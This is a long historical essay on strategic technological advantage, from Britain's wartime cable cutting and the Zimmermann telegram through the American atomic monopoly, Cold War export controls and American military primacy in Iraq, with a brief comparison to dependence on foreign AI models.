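Early on 5 August 1914, a few hours after declaring war, Britain cut Germany's cables in the English Channel, including two that ran from Emden to New York via the Azores. The Post Office ship *Alert* cut them, though Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, an article from the early 1920s, credits a cruiser. Britain later turned one of the Emden cables into its own Atlantic line. Germany attacked Britain's All Red Line in return. In September its cruiser *Nürnberg* cut the cable at Fanning Island, and in November the cruiser *Emden* sent men ashore to wreck the station in the Cocos Islands. Staff there had built a fake cable to mislead raiders, and they sent an alarm. An Australian cruiser destroyed the *Emden* the same day, and engineers soon repaired both breaks.

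Germany could still reach America by radio, which anyone could overhear, or by borrowing a neutral country's cables. President Woodrow Wilson let German diplomats send coded messages over the State Department's line because he hoped to arrange a peace. That line ran through London, and British codebreakers were reading the messages it carried.

On 16 January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, sent a proposal for Mexico over American diplomatic cables. If the United States entered the war, Germany offered Mexico an alliance and support in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers could read part of the telegram by the next day, but Britain needed a way to tell the Americans without admitting that it was spying on their cables. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, in an older code that the British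 knew better, so a British agent obtained a copy in Mexico City. Britain gave the text to the American ambassador in February, and newspapers printed it on 1 March. Many Americans thought it was a forgery until Zimmermann admitted on 3 March that it was real.

The United States declared war on 6 April. The telegram was probably not the main reason, since Germany had announced on 31 January that its submarines would sink neutral ships without warning, and in March they sank several American ones. But the telegram moved opinion in the western states, which had cared less about Atlantic shipping. It also shows that control of the cables was more useful for intercepting an enemy's messages than for cutting off its communications. If Germany had kept its own cables, Zimmermann would have had no reason to send his proposal through London.

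### Rivals' cables and radio

Other countries had already begun to reduce their dependence on British cables. American, French and German companies competed on the North Atlantic from the 1880s, and Germany laid its Emden cables in 1900 and 1904 partly to avoid British stations. An American company opened a Pacific cable in 1903, though Britain's Eastern Telegraph Company owned half of it. The war gave all these countries another reason to want independent lines.

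By 1921 British companies owned over 130,000 nautical miles of cable, American companies 71,000 and companies elsewhere 24,000, according to Encyclopedia Britannica. The world total, including government-run cables, was about 298,000, so British companies owned about 44 percent. Part of the drop from 80 percent comes from different ways of counting, but the American share was growing. Germany was slow to recover. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* reported that a new German cable was expected to be ready in October 1926, the first direct link between Germany and the United States since 1914.

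Britain controlled world communications for about sixty years, and radio did more than rival cables to weaken that control. A country with a powerful transmitter needed no islands, landing rights or repair ships. In the mid-1920s shortwave stations became much cheaper to run than cables, and in 1929 the British government had to arrange a merger between its cable and radio companies to save the cables from ruin.

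In a blog essay that compares the cables with AI, Reddy argues that this kind of leverage lasts as long as the alternatives are expensive or worse. He expects countries that rely on foreign AI models to face the same risk of restricted access. The comparison is useful, but Britain rarely refused service in peacetime, when its companies made their money by carrying everyone's messages. Britain used this leverage mainly in wartime, and each use led other governments to reduce their dependence on British cables.

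### Was Britain ever hegemon over Europe?

Lachmann counts nineteenth-century Britain among his three hegemons, and many theorists see the United States as its successor. The economic historian Patrick O'Brien (2003), in *The Governance of Globalization*, calls that succession "virtually a myth". He prefers "primacy" for Britain's position, meaning that it was first among several powers but did not make rules for the rest. He thinks only the United States after 1941 has combined force and consent on the scale that hegemony requires.

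The navy is his first piece of evidence. It equalled the fleets of any two rivals, but it could only bombard coasts, and Britain kept its troops out of European wars between 1815 and 1914, apart from the Crimean War of 1854 to 1856. So when Prussia and Austria invaded Denmark in 1864, Britain did not intervene, even though its prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had hinted that the Danes would not have to fight an attacker alone. Railways weakened the navy's hold further. *British Successes in 19th-Century Great Power Competition* (Johnson, Lampe and Wilson, 2023) notes that railways made continental states less vulnerable to blockade and let them move their armies faster.

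Money also limited British power. Between 1688 and 1815, O'Brien writes, Britain's real military spending rose fifteenfold while its economy only tripled. After 1815, Parliament refused to borrow or tax on that scale in peacetime. The pound was the world's main currency, but governments that believed in the gold standard and balanced budgets would not print pounds to pay for power. The United States, by contrast, could run deficits for decades because foreigners wanted dollars.

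O'Brien's one partial exception is that Britain persuaded much of Europe to lower tariffs from the 1840s to the 1870s. When protection returned after 1870, Britain relied on its own good example and called no conference to defend open trade. It forced its terms only on weak states, including China and the Ottoman Empire. O'Brien's complaint about theory has wide support. According to Lacher and Germann's *Before Hegemony* (2012), other critics had also found that theorists never explained how Britain's economic weight brought order to relations between states.

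Part of the disagreement is about words. Ferguson (2003), in *An Empire, If You Can Keep It*, observes that the British openly ran an empire, while Americans speak of "leadership" or, among academics, "hegemony". O'Brien also sets a standard that few states could meet. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in Project Syndicate's *American Hegemony or American Primacy?*, agrees that Britain was never as dominant as the United States is now, but doubts that even America has been a global hegemon, since its order covered less than half the world.

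O'Brien's own account of the Americas contains better evidence against his argument. He says that Britain's command of the sea forced the other European powers to respect the American policy of 1823, which closed the western hemisphere to new colonies. This policy was a rule, and for decades the British navy made France and Spain obey it. O'Brien treats London's repeated concessions to Washington as appeasement. War on the Rocks' *A Tale of Two Hegemons* describes them instead as the choices of a declining hegemon, which gave the United States a model for the international order it built after 1945.

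O'Brien is right about the European mainland, where Britain could not stop Prussia from uniting Germany and needed French, Russian and finally American help to defeat Germany. But "hegemon" fairly describes Britain at sea and in much of the world beyond Europe from 1815 until about 1900. In 1889 Hamilton promised a navy equal to any two others combined, but in 1922 Britain agreed by treaty to limit its battleship fleet to the size of the American one.

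## German rockets and the American atomic monopoly, 1939 to 1953

In the naval race before 1914, Germany matched Britain's best battleship within three years. During the Second World War, Germany and the United States each sought a bigger lead, in weapons their enemies could not copy in time. Germany fired the first ballistic missiles and flew jet fighters in 1944. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no other country had one for four years. That monopoly is probably the closest any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage, so writers on AI often discuss it.

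### What the German weapons could do

The V-2 was a 14-metre rocket that burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. It carried about a ton of explosive some 200 miles and came down faster than sound, so no gun or aircraft of the time could stop it. Wernher von Braun's engineers, working for the German army, first flew it successfully in October 1942. German crews first hit Paris and London with it on 8 September 1944.

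Germany built nearly 6,000 V-2s and fired about 3,000, almost all at London and Antwerp. They killed about 5,000 people, fewer than two per rocket. The deadliest one hit a crowded cinema in Antwerp and killed 567. The 3,000 warheads together held about 3,000 tons of explosive, less than British bombers dropped on Dortmund in a single raid in March 1945.

The German army's rocket programme cost roughly half a billion dollars in the dollars of the time, about a quarter of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb, but Germany's economy was much smaller. According to *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* (Neufeld, 2020), each V-2 rocket cost at least ten times as much as a V-1, a pilotless jet aircraft with a similar warhead. Germany launched about 22,000 V-1s, though British gunners and fighter pilots learned to shoot many of them down.

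Concentration camp prisoners dug the tunnels of the main V-2 factory, near Nordhausen, and assembled rockets there. Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths at the factory and its camp to the V-2, about twice the number of people killed in V-2 attacks.

The Messerschmitt Me 262 jet flew at about 540 miles an hour, roughly 100 faster than the best American escort fighters. Germany built about 1,400, but only a fraction ever fought. The engines needed an overhaul every few flying hours, and American pilots learned to catch the jets as they slowed down to land. The Me 163, a rocket fighter, used up its fuel in five minutes and had to glide home. Germany's jet was better than Britain's but came hardly any earlier. Britain put the slower Gloster Meteor into service in July 1944, the same month the Me 262 first saw combat.

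### Why production mattered more

German factories delivered 39,807 aircraft in 1944, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). American factories built about 96,000 that year, Soviet factories 40,000 and British factories 26,000. The Survey rated the German industry less than half as efficient as the American one. The US Army Air Forces bought 230,175 aircraft over the whole war. These included 34,625 heavy bombers, which accounted for only 5 percent of American arms spending, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe*.

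Germany could have built more aircraft much earlier. Until early 1943 its aircraft industry used less than half its capacity, and most factories ran a single shift. Hitler and Göring had accurate figures for the American building programme but dismissed them as impossible. Hitler's enthusiasm for secret weapons then held back aircraft production further, because the rockets competed for the same labour and materials. The US Strategic Bombing Survey attributed the American victory in the air more to the skill of fighter pilots than to better technology.

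A US Air Force history calls the bombardment of London and other cities "too little and too late" to affect the war. Neufeld thinks the weapons came too early, before anyone had reliable jet engines, accurate guidance or a nuclear warhead for a missile. Antwerp is a fair test of the two views. The Allies depended on its port for supplies, and Germany fired about 1,600 V-2s and thousands of V-1s at the city, but the port kept working. An earlier start against the English ports would have killed more people and might have delayed the Normandy landings, but it probably couldn't have stopped them because the missiles could barely hit a city.

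The Allies benefited from the V-2 more than Germany did. In the National WWII Museum interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward intercontinental missiles and space rockets by as much as a decade. The United States, the Soviet Union and France all took German rocket engineers home.

German chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and fear of a German bomb led the United States to build its own. But the German project never came close to building a bomb. Even with a workable design, Germany would have needed enormous plants to separate or make the explosive material, and it would have had to build them under Allied bombing.

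### How many bombs the United States had

The American stockpile figures in the table come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are much less certain. They come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament campaign. One megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

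| Year | American bombs | Total yield (megatons) | Soviet bombs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |

Some books give higher American figures. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 bombs for 1945, 110 for 1948 and 369 for 1950. Each of these is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, so they are probably the official figures moved forward by six months.

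The early American stockpile was less usable than even the official numbers imply. In April 1947 officials told President Harry Truman that the country had parts for only a handful of bombs, none of them assembled. A team of about forty needed two days to put one together. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first mass-produced model entered production only in March 1949. In 1948 the air force had about thirty B-29 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed foreign bases to reach most Soviet targets. In January 1949 its new commander of strategic bombers, Curtis LeMay, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one crew completed the mission as planned. The average miss was almost two miles.

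The war plans required more bombs each year. In September 1945 an air force study listed 66 Soviet cities as targets and called for at least 123 bombs. Halfmoon, the plan of May 1948, would have dropped the whole stockpile of 50 bombs on 20 cities. By December 1948 a plan called Trojan called for 133 bombs on 70 cities, and a year later Offtackle called for 220 on 104.

A committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied what the attack on 70 cities would achieve. In its report of May 1949, the committee assumed that every bomb would explode on target. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people. Yet it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army would still be able to advance into western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union had recently defeated Germany despite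 losing about 27 million people, ten times the committee's figure.

Until about 1949, the United States had an atomic monopoly but lacked the means to win a war quickly. Its enemies and its public mostly didn't know this. The government kept its stockpile totals for 1949 to 1961 secret until December 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

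### Secrecy and the Baruch Plan

The United States tried harder to keep its lead than Britain ever had. From 1944 an Anglo-American trust bought up uranium, chiefly from the Belgian Congo, partly to keep it from others. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 stopped the government from sharing bomb technology even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

At the same time, American officials discussed giving up the monopoly. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, the former head of a large public electricity authority, published a plan that was largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, since a country could use the same plants for power or for bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every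 dangerous plant, spreading the plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and have plants of their own, which would give them perhaps a year to respond.

The idea of putting dangerous technology under international control predated the atomic bomb. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews a book by Waqar Zaidi that traces "technological internationalism" from aviation to atomic energy. In 1932, for example, France proposed handing heavy bombers to the League of Nations.

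Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the atomic plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added that violators must be punished swiftly and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first promise never to make or use atomic bombs and would destroy existing ones within three months. Talks on inspection would follow, and the veto would stay. In July the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which probably made agreement harder. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union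 could still block them in the Security Council, so the vote had no effect.

The order of steps was a deeper problem than Baruch's refusal to allow a veto, which gets much of the blame and probably did make agreement harder. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and the United States would know how to make them whatever happened later. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs for a promise it could not check. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others couldn't arm. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, already had a bomb programme running at full speed and was unlikely to let foreigners manage it on any terms.

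### What the monopoly bought in Europe

The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in eastern Europe. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes came home without an agreement. Over the next three years communists took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and in February 1948 they took power in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet army was already in most of these countries or on their borders, and the United States never threatened to use the bomb to force Soviet troops out.

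The Soviet Union withdrew from northern Iran in the spring of 1946. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one. American protests probably mattered, and so did an Iranian promise of oil.

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western-held part of Berlin, although it had no atomic bombs and the United States had fifty. The monopoly did not deter a direct challenge to American troops. Truman responded with an airlift, which delivered about 2.3 million tons of supplies on some 278,000 flights. In July he also sent about sixty B-29s to Britain, which newspapers took for atomic bombers, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

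The bombers may explain why Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but didn't shoot them down. But Stalin had reason to avoid a war even apart from the bomb, because his country was still in ruins. He lifted the blockade in May 1949, after the airlift had supplied Berlin through the winter and a western embargo had hurt eastern Germany.

Saving money was a more certain benefit of the atomic monopoly. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1948, and it relied on the bomb to make up for the small army. The bomb may also have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody has shown that Stalin was planning one.

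### How the Soviet Union caught up

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on the splitting of uranium, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported a similar project there. Igor Kurchatov, another physicist, started a small Soviet programme in 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of the work and gave him almost unlimited labour, including prisoners.

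The most important of the spies was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki. Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist, reported separately on the same bomb, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied rough sketches. Beria suspected a trick, so it was valuable that his scientists could compare reports from more than one source. American codebreakers later identified Fuchs from wartime Soviet telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950.

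The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. It was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, with a yield of about 22 kilotons. Soviet scientists had a better design of their own but used the American one because they knew it would work. Their own design, tested in 1951, weighed about half as much and was nearly twice as powerful.

A congressional committee estimated in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviet Union at least eighteen months on the bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates one to two years. Both seem reasonable, but copying the bomb's design can't account for all the time saved, because the programme was mainly short of uranium and plutonium. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one, and the first reactor to make plutonium in quantity started only in June 1948. The first Soviet test came soon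 after there was enough plutonium for a bomb. Soviet troops had also found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov reportedly said that this alone had saved him a year.

Britain had a team of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but still took more than five years to build a bomb, from the decision in January 1947 to the first test in October 1952. Even a country that knew how the bomb worked needed reactors, chemical plants and money to build one. The Americans had also published an official history in August 1945 that explained which methods of making the explosive material had succeeded, and the Soviet government had it translated. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb was possible.

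American forecasts of how long the atomic monopoly would last varied widely. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, thought that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty, partly because he believed it had little usable uranium. In July 1949 the CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

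In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) finds that the Soviet Union eventually matched each later American improvement, so the United States could never keep its superiority or take advantage of it. He quotes Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who had helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal plan and who in 1950 called security through technical superiority "a most deadly illusion".

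### The calls for preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. He later denied having said so, but admitted it in 1959. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and eastern Germany.

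Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War in June 1950. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had helped to design the Nagasaki bomb, reportedly favoured attacking as soon as possible. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Days later a newspaper reported that Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, was offering to destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him, and Truman rebuked Matthews and later made him ambassador to Ireland. In a broadcast on 1 September, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

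### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the first four years. The Halfmoon war plan would have used every American bomb and left the Soviet army free to march west. But by 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five, and the United States still did not attack, even as its stockpile nearly quadrupled over the next three years.

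A belief that the lead would last can also explain only the early years. If Truman expected the monopoly to survive until 1953, he could wait. After September 1949 he knew it was over, and if that belief had been his reason for waiting, he should then have wanted to act quickly. Instead, he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 and greatly increased military spending after the Korean War began.

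Truman had moral objections to the atomic bomb, but they had limits. He told officials in July 1948 that it was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Yet he had authorised its use in 1945, and he let his generals plan to destroy dozens of cities if war came. He seems to have been unwilling to start such a war. Many Americans would have opposed starting one too, and the memory of Pearl Harbor made a surprise attack especially hard to defend.

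The difficulty of what would follow an attack best explains American restraint across the whole period. NSC-68, the policy paper that Truman's advisers gave him in April 1950, argued that an atomic strike probably would not make the Soviet government give in, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The United States would then have had to liberate its own allies and, to stop the Soviet Union from rebuilding, occupy the largest country in the world. It had not planned for an army anywhere near large enough to do this, and more bombs could not have replaced the troops needed to govern the survivors and guard the uranium mines.

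The idea of preventive war persisted after Truman left office. In September 1953, a few weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that a duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. The United States had more than a thousand nuclear bombs by then. But in January 1955 Eisenhower approved a policy that explicitly rejected preventive war.

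## The Soviet challenge and American military primacy, 1949 to 2026

When Dwight Eisenhower rejected preventive war in January 1955, the Soviet Union was behind the United States in bombs, bombers and nearly every civilian industry. Over the next 25 years it matched the American nuclear arsenal, but it never caught up in computers. The United States built computers into its weapons, and for about two decades after 1991 no other state could fight it on equal terms.

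### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The rocket that carried it, the R-7, had flown in August as the first intercontinental missile, so Americans realised that a Soviet warhead might soon reach them in half an hour. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, and the first American satellite, launched nearly four months later, weighed 14. The Soviet lead came from a weakness, because Soviet hydrogen bombs were heavier than American ones and needed a bigger rocket to carry them.

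The R-7 was a poor weapon because crews needed many hours to prepare it, on enormous launch pads that a bomber could easily find. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, nevertheless boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and some American estimates put the Soviet arsenal at hundreds by the early 1960s. In 1961 American spy satellites found only a handful. The United States had several times as many, so the "missile gap" was in America's favour.

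American science still benefited from the alarm over Sputnik. In 1958 Congress funded more science teaching and created the space agency NASA, and the Pentagon set up the research agency now called DARPA. Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches.

In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised to overtake American output per head by 1970, but the Soviet Union never came close. The CIA estimated that total Soviet output never rose much above half of the American level, and the Soviet Union had more people, so its output per head was an even smaller fraction. It did catch up in nuclear weapons, with more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970 and more warheads by the end of the 1970s. To do this it spent perhaps 15 percent of its output on the military, more than twice the American share.

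### Copying Western computers

At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to base its next large computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first Soviet versions appeared in 1972. Copying made sense because it let Soviet users run IBM's software, but it also meant that Soviet designers started on each generation of machines after the Americans had finished it.

According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the Soviet lag ranged from three years in memory chips to more than ten in fast magnetic storage. Most Soviet microprocessors followed American designs, and the Soviet version of Intel's 8086 came six years after the original. The agency measured these gaps by when comparable products were first delivered, and thought that accounting for quality and quantity would add several years. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors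 in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that.

A factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, suggests why even legal purchases didn't help much. A Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union a complete plant for making plated-wire memory, which stores computer data on magnetically coated wires. The firm handed over the plant in December 1976, the same year it stopped making plated-wire memory itself. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of capacity. In its report, the CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals and found no fault with the Japanese equipment.

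Soviet managers had little reason to adopt new technology, because the government rewarded them for meeting production quotas and retooling a factory put the quota at risk. Secrecy kept laboratories from learning what others had done, and some officials feared that computers would loosen their control of information. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer. Years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper.

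### How many years did CoCom cost Moscow?

In 1949 the United States and its allies began to coordinate an embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. The members met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to the bloc, such as advanced computers, telephone equipment and precision machine tools. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and any member could ask for exceptions. During the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better, members asked for thousands a year.

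The Soviet Union also stole technology it couldn't buy. In 1981 a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell began handing over records of these thefts. The records appear in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, by a panel that reviewed American export controls in 1987. Between 1976 and 1980 Soviet agents met more than 3,500 requests from industry, about half of the total, and roughly 70 percent of the items they obtained were under Western export controls. Soviet officials thought this had saved them $800 million in research, though the panel warned that they may have exaggerated their success.

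In CoCom's best-known failure, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, sold the Soviet Union $17 million worth of computer-controlled milling equipment in the early 1980s. A Leningrad shipyard used it to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder to track. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

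Estimates of the Soviet lag differ widely, even for the same industry.

| Source of estimate | Technology | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Pentagon export controls, 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 |
| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| Pentagon, mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4 to 6, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductor industry | 8 to 9 |
| National Academies panel, 1987 | Most technology with military and civilian uses | 5 to 10 |

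None of these figures measures what the embargo added. The Pentagon official, Maurice Mountain, claimed only that the controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years, and he was judging his own programme. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* points out that the CIA's 1986 report called export controls "possibly" a cause of the semiconductor gap and put more blame on Soviet management. If the Pentagon was right about microelectronics, theft and smuggling had halved the American lead in a decade. But the Pentagon was then arguing for stricter controls, and the National Academies panel found that the overall technology gap was not closing.

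Changes in the embargo provide a rough test of its effect. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but the Soviet Union did not catch up in between. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, report that even studies that set out to measure the controls' effect found no substantial evidence that it was significant. Galeev and Sastry nevertheless judge that CoCom worked, and the economist Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of the subject, thought it "probably" delayed Soviet weapons. A delay of a year or two in particular weapons fits all this evidence, but the embargo can't explain a ten-year lag in magnetic disks.

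Export controls probably mattered most for machines that make other machines. The National Academies panel thought that copying a chip was mostly a waste of effort, because the hard part was manufacturing it. But a few precision grinders for ball bearings could improve thousands of Soviet products, and an American company had legally sold the Soviet Union such grinders in the 1970s. A 1976 Pentagon report had therefore recommended controlling manufacturing know-how more strictly than finished goods. Britain had done the opposite before 1843, when it allowed the export of machine tools but banned that of spinning machines.

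### Offsetting Soviet numbers

The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with eastern Europe, had far more tanks in Europe than NATO did. In the 1950s Eisenhower made up for this with nuclear weapons, a policy the Pentagon now calls the first offset. The threat to use them became much less believable once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in reply. In the late 1970s Harold Brown, the defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, chose a second offset. They wanted sensors that could find Soviet tanks far behind the front, and missiles and bombs accurate enough to destroy the tanks before they reached it.

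Laser-guided bombs had already proved effective in Vietnam. American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge from 1965 without bringing it down for good. In May 1972 a single raid with laser-guided bombs knocked a span off its supports.

Greater accuracy sharply reduces the number of bombs needed to destroy a target. If half of all bombs land within a distance *c* of the aiming point, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance *r* is about 1 − 2^(−(*r*/*c*)²). If a bomb must land within 10 metres to destroy its target, an unguided bomb with a *c* of 100 metres has a 0.7 percent chance of success, and a commander needs over 330 of them for a 90 percent chance. A single guided bomb with a *c* of 5 metres has a 94 percent chance.

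Stealth aircraft deflect or absorb radar waves so that little of the signal returns to the receiver. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how much signal it reflects. Cutting the cross-section to a ten-thousandth therefore reduces the range to a tenth, for example from 200 kilometres to 20. The physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published part of the method for calculating these reflections in Moscow in 1962, because Soviet officials saw no military use for it. The US Air Force had his work translated, and Lockheed's engineers used it to design the F-117, which entered service in 1983.

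All of this needed small, fast and reliable electronics, which the Soviet Union found hardest to make. In 1984 Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, said publicly that accurate conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. He wanted his country to build these conventional weapons too, and lost his post that September. The CIA's 1985 report noted that Soviet designers had avoided weapons that depended on computers and would soon have to change. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before anyone had tested the second offset against it.

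### The Gulf War

The United States fought Iraq, a weaker opponent with Soviet equipment. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition attacked on 17 January 1991. After more than five weeks of bombing, the ground war lasted 100 hours.

| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in the area | About 795,000 | 200,000 to 400,000 |
| Killed in battle | About 240, including 148 Americans | Probably over 20,000; estimates run from under 10,000 to 100,000 |
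| Tanks lost | Very few | About 2,600 of 3,500 |
| Aeroplanes lost in combat | 38 | About 35 in the air and over 100 on the ground; more than 100 others fled to Iran |

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi fire destroyed no American Abrams tanks. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle. In the deadliest Iraqi attack, a ballistic missile descended from the V-2 hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks, but nobody has confirmed that they destroyed any.

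Television made the guided bombs famous, but they were only about 8 percent of the munitions that American aircraft dropped. The air force claimed that the F-117 hit its target 80 percent of the time, but Congress's auditors later put the figure at 41 to 60 percent. The F-117 was still far more accurate than any earlier bomber, and Iraq didn't shoot one down.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone can't explain such low losses. US Marines in old M60 tanks, which lacked the Abrams's armour and heat-sensing sights, also lost very few men against Iraqi armoured units. Iraqi crews had piled up sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and many units posted no lookouts. Biddle thought that the new weapons made these mistakes far deadlier, and that a more skilful enemy would have suffered much less. Kitchener's opponents at Omdurman had also exposed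 themselves to his weapons, by attacking across open ground.

### What primacy could impose

The American lead over regional powers lasted for more than two decades after the Cold War, according to CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, until Serbia withdrew from Kosovo, and NATO lost no one in combat. Serbia shot down one F-117 stealth aircraft with a Soviet missile system designed in the 1950s. Stealth shortens the range at which radar can detect an aircraft but does not make it invisible, and the Serbian crew had worked out where to wait for the F-117.

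The United States could also overthrow governments. In late 2001 a few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers, with air support and Afghan allies, drove the Taliban from power in about two months. In 2003 American and British troops took three weeks to reach Baghdad, and about 140 Americans died before President George W. Bush announced on 1 May that major combat was over. About 4,300 more Americans died in Iraq over the next eight years, along with well over 100,000 Iraqis.

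Iraqi insurgents made roadside bombs from old artillery shells and set them off with mobile phones. These bombs caused about half of American combat deaths. American sensors that could detect a tank at night could not distinguish insurgents from civilians. The Pentagon spent about 18 billion dollars on jammers, detectors and other countermeasures, and insurgents switched to simpler triggers such as wires and pressure plates.

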